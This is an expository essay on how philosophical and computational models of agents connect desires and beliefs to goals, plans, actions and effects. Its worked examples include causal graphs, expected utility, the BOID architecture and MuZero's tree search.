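# From Desires to Plans, Actions and Effects: How Models of Agents Connect Them

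## The parts of the chain and how a causal model represents them

An agent is a being, or more loosely a system, that can act. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists explain an agent's action in much the same way, by saying that the agent wanted something, expected the action to bring it about, and acted for that reason. For example, "Mr Jones turned on the sprinkler to make his lawn green" connects a desire to an effect through a plan and an action.

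The sentence is also puzzling because it explains the watering by the greenness, yet the lawn turns green days after Mr Jones turns on the sprinkler, and causes do not come after their effects. The lawn may never turn green at all, for instance if the hose has split. Mr Jones has still turned on the water in order to make the grass green, but there is never any green grass that could have caused him to do it.

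The usual answer is that Mr Jones's desire for green grass and his belief that watering will produce it cause his action, and the future lawn causes nothing. Both the desire and the belief exist before he acts. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave this answer in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They argued that the desire and the belief are "present before the action" and so belong among its antecedent conditions, just as the hot water does when a physicist explains why a thermometer rises. Spinoza made a similar argument in the seventeenth century, in the preface to *Ethics Part 4, Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions*. He wrote that when we call being lived in the "final cause" of a house, we mean only that a man pictured the comforts of home life and so wanted to build one. That desire is an ordinary cause that exists before the house does.

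Hempel and Oppenheim warned that it is easy to invent a motive for an action after the fact, and that such an explanation is worth little unless someone can test whether the agent had the motive and can say what people with that motive generally do. Donald Davidson's argument that reasons are causes persuaded most of the field, though some philosophers hold that naming a goal makes an action intelligible without naming a cause of it.

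### The terms

The example of Mr Jones and his sprinkler comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, members of a research group that uses causal models to study agents. The definitions use the same example.

A *desire* is a state that favours some outcomes over others and, together with beliefs, moves the agent to act. Mr Jones, for example, prefers green grass to brown. Formal models represent desire as a number called utility or reward. A *belief* is the agent's representation of how the world is and of what its actions would cause. Mr Jones believes that it has not rained this week and that water makes grass grow. Neither the desire nor the belief alone would make him act. Aristotle's practical syllogism joins the two, with the goal as one premise and the means of reaching it as the other. Mr Jones wants the grass to be green and believes that watering will make it green, so he waters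 it.

A *goal* is an outcome the agent has decided to pursue, not just one it wants. Mr Jones wants a green lawn and a pond, but only the lawn is a goal, because he has never done anything about the pond and does not intend to.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to bring about a goal. It may contain conditions, such as "look at the sky after breakfast, and if it is dry, lay out the hose, turn on the water and come back in an hour to turn it off". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent may observe, such as "on when it is dry, off when it rains". It has no last step, and it covers even situations that never arise. An *intention* is a commitment to a plan that persists until the agent carries it out, drops it or reconsiders it. If Mr Jones decides on Friday to water on Saturday, he still has the intention while he sleeps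 that night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Davidson at first held that an intention is just a matching desire and belief, but philosophers of action now widely think it is something more.

On what the encyclopedia calls the standard conception, an event is an *action* if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally, but alerting him is still something you did. An *effect* is any change that the action causes, whether or not the agent wanted it. The greener grass and the water bill are both effects of the watering.

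### Variables, arrows and interventions

All of these definitions use the word "cause", which a *causal model* makes precise. The model consists of a set of variables and, for each one, a rule for how its direct causes produce its value. A graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, define a causal model as one that predicts the effects of *interventions*, which change the value of a variable from outside the model.

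In *Causality*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues work through a model with two variables, the sprinkler today and the grass tomorrow, and an arrow from the first to the second. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.30. If it is on, the grass is certain to turn green; if it is off, the grass still turns green with probability 0.30. The probability of "on and green" is therefore 0.30, "off and green" 0.21, and "off and brown" 0.49.

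Now suppose a neighbour sees that the grass is green. The total probability of green grass is 0.51, of which 0.30 comes from cases where the sprinkler was on, so the neighbour should put the probability that it was on at about 0.59. If the neighbour instead paints the grass green, that probability stays at 0.30, because the grass's colour is then no evidence about whether the sprinkler was on.

On a graph, the difference appears as deleted arrows. Mooij (2018), in *Causality I*, describes a perfect intervention as a change enforced from outside that fixes some variables and leaves the rest of the system untouched. The intervention removes every arrow into those variables, because their usual causes no longer affect them. Setting the grass to green is written do(grass = green).

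Observational data alone, however much is collected, cannot show what an intervention would do. The same three probabilities would also fit a graph with the arrow reversed, running from grass to sprinkler. Turning on the sprinkler raises the chance of green grass to 1 under the original arrow, but would leave it at 0.51 under the reversed one. Choosing between the graphs therefore requires an experiment or prior knowledge of how lawns work.

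An agent deciding what to do needs to know the effects of intervening, as a second version of the example from Hammond and colleagues shows. It rains with probability 0.30, the sprinkler is on exactly when it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler is on. This is a *structural* causal model because deterministic equations set the two variables in the graph, the sprinkler and the grass, and all the randomness comes from a background variable, the rain. Someone who observes that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is raining and that the grass will certainly turn green. Someone who switches the sprinkler off whatever the weather replaces its equation with "off", so the grass turns green only if it rains, with probability 0.30. A gardener who used the first probability to predict the effect of leaving the sprinkler off would expect green grass and be wrong with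 probability 0.70.

### Decisions, chances and utilities

So far the model treats the sprinkler as the same kind of variable as the rain. To add an agent, the modeller sorts the variables into three types. *Chance nodes*, drawn as circles, are variables whose values the environment determines. *Decision nodes*, drawn as squares, are variables whose values the agent chooses. *Utility nodes*, drawn as diamonds, represent quantities the agent tries to make large. In Mr Jones's case, rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is a decision node and the greenness of the grass is a utility node.

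Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe before it chooses, and modellers usually draw them dashed. The arrow from rain to sprinkler means that Mr Jones looks out of the window before deciding whether to turn the sprinkler on. The decision node has no rule until the agent supplies one, called the policy. Once Mr Jones has adopted the policy of turning the sprinkler on when it is dry, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model from which anyone can compute the results.

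*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper largely from the AI company DeepMind, gives a smaller example. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares and chooses, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position, X, matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The utility, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The graph is D → X → U, where D is a decision variable, X a chance variable and U a utility variable. No arrow points into D, because the mouse sees nothing useful before it chooses.

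The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the mouse chooses right, it either arrives there and probably finds the cheese, or slips left and probably does not:

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

Because the utility is either 1 or 0, these figures are also the mouse's chances of eating. A mouse that went right with probability r would have an expected utility of 0.30 + 0.40r, which is largest when r is 1, so the best policy is always to go right.

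A policy becomes more than a single move once the mouse can observe something. If the cheese's position has its own chance node, and the mouse sees that position before choosing, there are four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, go towards the cheese, or go away from it. Going towards the cheese is worth 0.75, since only the ice can make it fail. That is just 0.05 more than the mouse could get without seeing the cheese, because the cheese is nearly always on the right.

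The original diagram has nodes for what the mouse does and what it gets, but none for what it believes. The probabilities 0.75 and 0.9 describe both the actual ice and cheese and what the mouse takes into account. This causes no problem as long as the mouse is right about its world. Suppose instead that it wrongly expects the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. It then values going left at 0.70, so it goes left, but it finds cheese only 30% of the time. The mouse chooses based on its prediction, but the facts determine whether it succeeds, which also answers the puzzle about Mr Jones.

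A node's type also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure that uses experiments to classify variables as decision, chance or utility variables, and they point out that if the modeller omits a utility, its direct causes look like utilities. Without U, the mouse would seem to want to be on the right for its own sake. They ask modellers to choose variables that somebody could measure and set, since otherwise the arrows have no clear meaning. Even then, conclusions about agency apply only to the choices in the model. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

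### Inside the agent, or only "as if"

Someone who draws the mouse's diagram might be making either of two claims, and the arithmetic is the same for both. They might be claiming that states in the mouse's head represent the ice, the cheese and the value of cheese, and that these states cause the mouse to turn right. Or they might be claiming only that the mouse behaves as if this were so, and that the description predicts its behavior well.

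The second reading goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an internal matter of fact that outsiders can make good guesses about. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from physics (the muscles, the friction of the ice) and from design (what legs and noses are for).

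In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that talk of beliefs and desires picks out patterns in human affairs that persist through a great deal of physical disturbance, so this account does not imply that beliefs are made up. An observer who knew only the physics would find the success of such talk miraculous.

The obvious worry is that the intentional stance applies too easily. We could say that a thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room at 65 degrees and thinks that closing the switch will get it there. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett gives a sensible condition for attributing wants and thoughts: they should unify cases that no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single mechanism explains just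 those cases, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" covers them all. A single mechanism does explain a simple thermostat, so wants and thoughts add nothing. Stephen Stich raises a different objection: people often believe and want irrational things, and we learn little about these from a method that begins by assuming rationality.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who hold that desires and beliefs cause actions are realists about those states. Researchers who model artificial agents tend to be more cautious. MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction", and Kenton and colleagues present their definition of an agent as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it.

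The choice of reading matters for the puzzle because Hempel and Oppenheim's answer depends on the stronger one. They say that a desire and a belief existed beforehand and produced the action. If nothing in the mouse represents cheese, something else must explain why its behaviour fits the cheese so well, perhaps a habit left over from earlier trials or an inherited tendency to turn right. Either would send the mouse to the right-hand square just as surely as a calculation of 0.70 against 0.30, so watching it go there doesn't show which explanation is correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore ask what the mouse would do if someone changed the ice or moved the cheese.

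## How desires give rise to goals

The modeller entered the mouse's desire for cheese in the diagram as a number. Mr Jones's desire for green grass has not been specified this way, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. They agree more about what usually accompanies a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make herself a cup, and she also enjoys the thought of tea, dislikes being without it, keeps thinking about it, and judges that having some would be a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these facts makes it true that she wants tea, and so over how wanting leads to action.

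### What a desire is

On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. In the philosopher Michael Smith's version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. Smith includes belief because a simpler version, on which to want something is just to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, implies that anyone with a stutter wants to stutter. His version predicts that if Nora wants tea, she will go to the cupboard if she thinks the tea is there and to the shop if she thinks it has run out, unless she is asleep or wants something else more.

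Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, yet he doesn't want one. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action, and producing double faults is not the function of the player's belief. The theory also has trouble with desires that no action could satisfy, such as wanting never to have been born. Its defenders often call these wishes rather than desires.

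A different theory identifies desire with a tendency to pleasure. To want tea is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that you have tea and displeasure when it seems that you don't. We can't predict from this alone how anyone will act. Galen Strawson, who defends the theory, argues that a creature that could feel but never act could still have desires. Carolyn Morillo connects pleasure to action by identifying episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. She argues that this release, together with belief, causes action. The evidence is against equating pleasure with dopamine release, though not against some looser connection between them. The encyclopedia reports that rats without their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs cause pleasure without acting on that system.

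Timothy Schroeder looks at the same reward system and concludes that desire drives reward-based learning. On his theory, Nora wants tea if her brain uses representations of tea as a signal for learning, so that she becomes more likely to repeat what led to tea before. The theory predicts action indirectly, and such learning could produce an action without any forecast of its result, like the habit that might send the mouse to the right. It also implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to get one, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

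Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to want something is for it to appear good. This appearance differs from a belief, much as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. The theory predicts that people will be drawn to what looks good to them, even when they judge that something else would be better. The theory has difficulty with animals, because rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat.

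None of these theorists denies that action, pleasure, learning and apparent goodness usually go together, and some philosophers define a desire as any state with enough of these features. The disposition theory gives the most direct explanation of action, but if wanting tea is just being disposed to get it, "she made tea because she wanted some" explains rather little. Morillo makes this point in arguing that desire must be separate from the action it explains.

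Desires also have strengths. The usual test is which desire a person acts on when she believes she can satisfy only one. The test is imperfect, since a sleepy parent may do less for a child without caring less about the child's welfare. Decision theorists, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derive a finer measure from preferences between gambles. Give Mr Jones's green lawn a utility of 1 and a brown one 0. If he is indifferent between a patchy lawn for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of green and a 0.4 chance of brown, the patchy lawn has a utility of 0.6. (Active inference, a theory of how brains choose actions, instead writes desires as preferences about what the agent expects to observe.)

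### From ends to means

People want most things only as a means to something else. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, explains how they come to want them. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) divides the theory into two claims. The first is that a person is motivated to do something if and only if she desires an end and believes that doing it would raise the probability of that end. The second is that reasoning creates a desire for a means if and only if it combines a desire for an end with a belief that the means would make the end more probable, and eliminates the desire for the means if and only if it breaks up such a combination.

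Suppose that Mr Jones wants to stay alert for a long meeting this afternoon. He believes that drinking coffee would help, so he wants coffee. He has none at home, but he believes that walking to the café would get him some, so he wants to walk to the café. The chain has one original desire, two beliefs and two derived desires:

wants to stay alert + believes coffee helps → wants coffee

wants coffee + believes the café has it → wants to walk to the café

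The strength of a derived desire should depend on how useful the means seems. Suppose staying alert is worth 10 to Mr Jones, and he thinks his chance of staying alert is 0.5 without coffee and 0.9 with it. Coffee is then worth (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 to him. If he thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the café is open, walking there is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, before subtracting anything for the effort.

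Now suppose that his doctor convinces him that coffee no longer has any effect on him. He stops wanting coffee and stops wanting to walk to the café, although he still believes that the café sells coffee. He still wants to stay alert, so he might try a cold shower. If instead a neighbour tells him that the café is closed, he loses only the desire to walk there. He still wants coffee and may ask the neighbour for some. If his colleagues cancel the meeting and he no longer cares about staying alert, he loses the derived desires for coffee and for the walk, but he still believes that coffee would keep him alert and that the café sells it.

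These results assume that Mr Jones keeps track of his reasons and that he has no other desire for coffee. If he likes the taste, he may go to the café anyway. The claim is also limited to reasoning, but desires can change without reasoning, as when smoking creates a craving for cigarettes.

In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason build the same dependence into a logic for artificial agents. In their example, a traveller unpacking in a hotel finds that he has forgotten his toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime, and brushing requires toothpaste, so he acquires a desire for toothpaste with the same priority. He doesn't know where to buy any, so he also acquires a desire to know where a drugstore is. When he later happens to pass one, he recognises the opportunity and goes in. If something cancels the original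 desire, the desires derived from it lapse.

Thomas Nagel found it puzzling that wanting an end can move someone to take the means. Thirst moves people to drink, but it is less clear why it should move them to put a coin in a slot. The belief that the coin will produce a drink may not be enough to explain this. Christine Korsgaard points out that we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends but is not moved to take them. Both conclude that a rational person is moved to take the means because she recognises that she has reason to.

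Finlay replies in *Motivation to the Means* that to desire an end is already to be motivated towards whatever one believes to be the means. On his account, Korsgaard's being would not really desire its end. This closes the gap between desire and motivation by making the motivation part of what desire is, so no experiment could find someone who had the desire but lacked all motivation towards the believed means. Sinhababu defends the Humean theory as a claim about human psychology, which evidence could refute. His version is therefore riskier, but more useful to anyone who wants to know whether the causal chain is real.

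### Whether a judgement can move someone without a prior desire

John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon deny that all motivation starts with desire. They argue that the judgement that an action is good, or that one has reason to do it, can motivate a person even if the action serves no desire she already had. For example, someone may go to a parents' meeting only because she judges that it would be good to go. Even if she must also have wanted to go, that does not settle the dispute, which is about whether her judgement produced that desire.

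Much of the interest in this question comes from ethics. Many philosophers hold that moral judgements are beliefs and that these judgements can motivate people by themselves. The Humean theory holds that no belief can do this. If all three claims were true, nobody would ever make a moral judgement. People do make them, so at least one of the claims must be false.

Michael Smith tries to keep all the claims by weakening the Humean one. He agrees that a desire and a belief lie behind every action, but he thinks a belief about what one would want if fully rational can create a new desire. In his earlier dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), Sinhababu objects that this gives up the central Humean idea. Hume called reason the slave of the passions, but on Smith's view reason "can raise an army of new desires to oppose them". Sinhababu instead gives up the claim that moral judgements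 motivate by themselves. He thinks these judgements are beliefs that usually come from feelings such as guilt and horror, and that the emotional dispositions behind those feelings already contain desires.

Stephen Darwall argues against Sinhababu's theory with the case of Roberta, who learns about other people's suffering, reacts with shock and dismay, and forms a desire to help, apparently from her new beliefs alone. Sinhababu replies that her dismay is evidence that she was already averse to suffering, because desires cause displeasure when what we want becomes less likely or when we vividly imagine not getting it, and beliefs alone don't. He also explains the feeling of duty as an aversion. Someone who takes promises seriously becomes anxious when she may have to break one, thinks about the person she promised, and is relieved to find a way out, all of which are typical effects of an aversion.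 An opponent could say that beliefs about duty have these effects too, but those beliefs would then work just like desires, and Sinhababu's theory would be simpler.

This is a good reply to Darwall, because Roberta's distress is part of the case. It is weaker against people who do their duty without feeling much. Some philosophers think this lack of feeling is how action from a judgement of goodness differs from action from desire. Sinhababu can say that motivation and feeling have different triggers. His aversion to being naked in public makes him dress every morning, but he feels it only when he vividly imagines being naked. That is plausible, but it means that a calm, dutiful action can't refute him. To test his view, we would have to look for signs of the aversion on other occasions, for instance when the person vividly imagines failing in the duty.

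David Lewis gave a mathematical argument against equating desire with belief in goodness. Suppose that the strength of Mr Jones's desire to donate to a food bank always equals the probability he assigns to donating being good. At first he assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two independent claims, that he will donate and that donating is good. He then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, so his probability that donating is good rises to 2/3. Next he learns that he will donate. Two cases remain, and donating is good in only one of them, so the probability falls to 1/2. But in the decision theory Lewis uses, the desirability of donating depends only on the cases in which he donates, so learning that he will donate cannot change it. His desire would therefore have to stay at 2/3 according to the decision theory, but fall to 1/2 to match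 his belief.

Huw Price and others have responded by formulating the link between desire and goodness differently, and John Broome doubts that decision theory formalises the right things to settle the matter. Lewis's argument also does not fully rule out the views of McDowell and Scanlon, who need only say that judgements can motivate, not that desires are judgements. Even if they are right, the sprinkler puzzle has the same kind of answer, because a judgement that green grass would be good exists before the grass turns green, just as a desire for green grass does.

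### From conflicting desires to goals

Mr Jones's desires for alertness, coffee and a walk fit together, but most people also want things they can't have, or can't have together, and must decide which to pursue. Classical AI planning programs avoid this problem because someone gives them a goal at the start. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, argues that choosing goals and making plans have to happen together. A traveller may discover only while working out the details that the trip costs too much and requires too much time in transit, and the reasonable response is then to drop some of the stops.

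Thomason calls the desires an agent begins with *wishes* and those it keeps as goals *wants*. His logic represents beliefs and desires as *default rules*, which have the form "if A, then C, unless something contradicts C". Applying as many rules as possible without contradiction produces an *extension*, a consistent set of beliefs and goals. If rules conflict, there may be several extensions.

Beliefs take priority over desires. For example, a hiker expects rain, believes that rain will make her wet, and would prefer to stay dry. The logic gives one extension, in which it rains and she gets wet, because any other result would be wishful thinking. Now suppose that once wet she would like to change into dry clothes, but that changing means walking home, which adds two hours of walking she would rather avoid. There are now two extensions, one in which she gets dry and walks, and another in which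 she stays wet and avoids the walk. She needs something besides the logic, such as utilities, to choose between them.

Giving beliefs priority over desires doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. Suppose someone wants decaf coffee, knows she can have it only if the café stocks it, and has no idea whether it does. Nothing contradicts her having decaf, so the rules let her conclude that she will have it, and therefore that the café stocks it. To prevent this, Thomason adds plans and requires every goal to follow from the agent's beliefs together with the steps of a plan. For example, wanting block A to be on block B is not enough to make it a goal, but the plan "move A onto B" is, because the agent's beliefs about moving blocks imply that A will end up on B.

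An agent can use utilities to settle conflicts between desires, but it should not use them to settle conflicts between beliefs. If it wants both A and B on top of C, where only one fits, it may pick the result it likes better. But if it has reason to believe that A is on C and reason to believe that B is on C, picking the more attractive belief could make its plan depend on something false. It would do better to look, or, if failure would do no harm, to try one plan and keep the other in reserve.

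Default rules also handle compromise badly. Wassel and Thomason describe a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as she wants to keep to her diet. A low-calorie dessert would be a sensible compromise, but she has no direct desire for it, so it appears in neither extension. A utility function could give the compromise a high value for partly satisfying both desires, but someone would have to supply the numbers.

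### Settling conflicts by ranking

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) extends Thomason's approach to agents that also have duties and earlier decisions. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of the four has its own set of rules, and a ranking determines which set the agent applies first. Of the 24 possible rankings, Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that applied the desire "I take a long vacation" before the belief "I can't get time off" would conclude that it had the time off. They call an agent *social* if its obligations outrank its desires and *selfish* if its desires outrank its obligations. A *stable* agent ranks its earlier intentions above both, so it doesn't abandon a decision whenever a new desire or obligation comes up.

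The ranking matters in one of their examples. An agent intends to go to a conference and is obliged not to spend too much on it. It can stay within budget by combining a cheap flight with a better hotel or an expensive flight with a cheap hotel. It wants the better hotel, but the secretary has already booked an expensive flight.

A social agent ranks its beliefs first, followed by its intentions, obligations and desires. It starts from the expensive flight and adds its intention to go to the conference. Next it applies the obligation to stay within budget. The agent returns to its beliefs after every new conclusion, and these now imply that the hotel must be cheap. It considers its desire for a better hotel last and drops it because it contradicts this conclusion. The agent goes to the conference and stays in the cheap hotel.

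A selfish agent ranks desires above obligations. It also starts with the expensive flight and the intention to go, but it then adds the better hotel. The flight and hotel together exceed the budget, so the agent gives up the obligation. Both agents have the same beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and they end up with different goals only because they apply the rules in a different order.

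This makes a BOID agent's choice easy to trace, but ranking whole sets of rules is crude because a strictly social agent would give up its strongest desire to meet the most trivial obligation. Broersen and colleagues suggest that later work attach gains and losses to individual rules, which would bring the system closer to expected utility.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, criticize the rankings for a different reason, which is that they hide the agent's reasons. For example, someone on the way to meet a friend for lunch might see a drowning child. The original system contains the rules "if you promised, meet your friend" and "if a child is drowning, help", and the programmer ranks the rule about the child higher. The rules don't include the reason for this ranking. Their revised system, BOID*, adds rules that start from an anticipated result: "in order to save a life, help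 the child" and "in order not to break a promise, meet your friend". The agent can then compare the purposes of the two actions.

The new rules also deal with the decaf problem. The agent can use "In order to have decaf, it must be available" to work out what it needs to check, but not to conclude that the café has decaf. Longer chains work in the same way. To have dinner the agent needs to buy pasta, and to buy pasta it needs to go to the supermarket, so a desire for dinner gives it a reason to go there. However, BOID* still needs a ranking. Comparing purposes explains why the agent helps the child, but only if the agent already values a life above a promise, and that ranking has to come from outside the comparison.

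## How plans are built and compared by their predicted consequences

An agent that has chosen a goal must still work out how to achieve it. Suppose Mr Jones's goal is to reach a meeting in town by ten o'clock, and he could take the train or drive. He can plan backward from the meeting to something he can do now, or forward from where he is by predicting where each action would lead.

### Working backwards from the goal

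Aristotle described deliberation as reasoning backward from an end, through the means to it, until we reach something we can do immediately, so that the last step we think of is the first one we take. Classical planning programs in AI can do this with lists of facts. The programmer supplies the goal, the current facts and the available actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true for it to be possible, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The program returns a sequence of actions.

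The program picks a condition that the goal requires and that doesn't hold yet. It finds an action that would make the condition true, adds the action to the plan, and adds the action's preconditions to the list of things still to achieve. It stops when everything left on the list is already true. For Mr Jones:

be in town ← take the train, which requires a ticket

have a ticket ← buy one, which requires being at the station with the fare

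be at the station ← walk there, which requires being at home

He is at home and has the fare, so the search ends. Reading the actions from the bottom up gives the plan: walk to the station, buy a ticket, take the train.

The steps can interfere with each other. If Mr Jones spends his train fare on a taxi to the station, he removes a precondition for buying the ticket. The program therefore has to check whether any step undoes something that another step requires and, if so, reorder or replace the steps.

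Working backwards keeps the search small because the program skips actions unrelated to the goal, such as watering the lawn. But the plan it finds is only one way to reach the goal, and driving would have been another. In its simplest form, the method also assumes that every action has its listed effects, so it cannot account for a train that is late one morning in ten. To choose between the train and the car, Mr Jones has to predict what would happen if he took each.

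### Predicting forwards and scoring the results

In forward search, an agent starts from its present situation and uses a *world model*, which is whatever lets it predict the results of actions it has not taken. For each available action, it predicts the situation that would follow, or several possible situations with their probabilities. It repeats this from each predicted situation, building a branching tree, and assigns a utility to the end of each branch.

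To compare plans, the agent works from the ends of the branches back to the start. Where chance decides what happens next, it averages the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. Where the agent itself will decide, it keeps the branch with the highest value. The result is a conditional plan that covers every decision point in the tree. The value of any plan is its expected utility:

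EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | do(plan)) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and the intervention marked by "do" is carrying out the plan. (Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use when the choice is itself evidence about the outcome.)

Suppose reaching the meeting is worth 100 to Mr Jones. The train costs 20 and arrives in time with probability 0.9. The car costs 5 and gets him there only if the road is clear, which has probability 0.7.

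train: 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70

car: 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65

The train looks better. But Mr Jones could also pay 2 for a traffic report and then choose. If the report is always right, he will learn with probability 0.7 that the road is clear. He will then drive, which is worth 100 − 5 = 95. Otherwise he will take the train, which is still worth 70.

check, then choose: 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 − 2 = 66.5 + 21 − 2 = 85.5

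Checking the traffic first is worth 15.5 more to Mr Jones than simply taking the train, because he predicts that he will know more in a few minutes and will act on it. His world model therefore has to include his own later beliefs and choices. If it contained only roads and trains, checking would seem to lower the plan's value by 2 without any benefit, since it doesn't clear the road or bring him closer to town.

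The report is useful only if it could change what he does. If it is right 80% of the time, whether or not the road is clear, the plan is still worth 77.5. If it is right only 55% of the time, a report of a clear road raises the probability of a clear road only from 0.70 to 0.74. Driving would then be worth 69, so he would take the train after either report. Paying for the report would leave him with 68, so he should go straight to the station without it.

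Large trees take a lot of work to evaluate because choices alternate with chance events. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, explains that a maximum of maximums is just a maximum and an average of averages is just an average, but a mix of the two can't be simplified this way. The agent therefore has to evaluate the tree level by level.

### Cutting the search short

In chess, the number of possible move sequences grows quickly with their length. A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and about 590 trillion of ten. No program can follow them all to the end of the game, so chess programs stop after some number of moves and estimate the value of the position reached. In recent programs, a neural network trained on earlier games to predict who will win makes this estimate.

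*Monte Carlo tree search* uses such estimates to decide which branches to explore further. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called MuZero, which also learns its own world model. One learned function turns what MuZero has observed, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of how well things will go from there.

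Training adjusts these functions until the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities are accurate. MuZero's world model therefore needs to predict only what matters for choosing a move, and its hidden states need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

Before each move, MuZero runs many simulations. Each one begins at the current position and follows the tree, at every point taking the action with the highest score:

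score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have taken action a from this point, and P(a) is the probability that the network first gave to a. N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken a, and N is the total for all actions. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, while the second favours actions that the network gave a high probability but the search has hardly tried.

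When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, MuZero adds it and uses its network to estimate the position's value. It then updates the average value of each action along the path to that position.

For example, suppose MuZero has run 16 simulations from a position with two moves. Move A has an average result of 0.60 from 12 simulations and an initial probability of 0.6. Move B has an average result of 0.55 from 4 simulations and an initial probability of 0.4.

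A: 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.83

B: 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.95

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average. If the simulation returns a poor result of 0.25, B's average falls to 0.49 and its score to 0.834. A's score is now 0.838, so the search goes back to A. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and then favours the moves that the search visited most often.

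In chess, Go and shogi, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that searched using the true rules. During a search, MuZero was given only one of those rules, which moves were legal in the current position. In Go it still matched AlphaZero when both had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches used in training. In Atari games, extra search helped much less, and performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate there, which would explain the result, since searching further doesn't improve an inaccurate model's predictions.

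### Stored policies

An agent that has learned a policy can use it to choose an action for the current situation without searching or predicting what the action will lead to.

Chess programs allow a direct comparison, because a researcher can take a program that searches and switch the search off. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same approach. They ran a tournament and calculated Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength in chess:

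| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By the standard Elo formula, AlphaZero with search should score about 98% of the points against its own policy network playing without search. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the search.

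Leela's policy network, however, is rated 300 points above AlphaZero's value network and less than 200 below AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks of their own to play without search. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games, and trained the networks to reproduce these estimates. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people. It can't have done so by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that no one has played before. So strong play alone doesn't show that a program is searching. (A network may also look ahead internally even if nobody gave it a search procedure, which its moves alone wouldn't reveal.)

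The networks that estimate the chance of winning are an intermediate case, because they predict how good each move is without computing the positions it would lead to. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, without any forecast.

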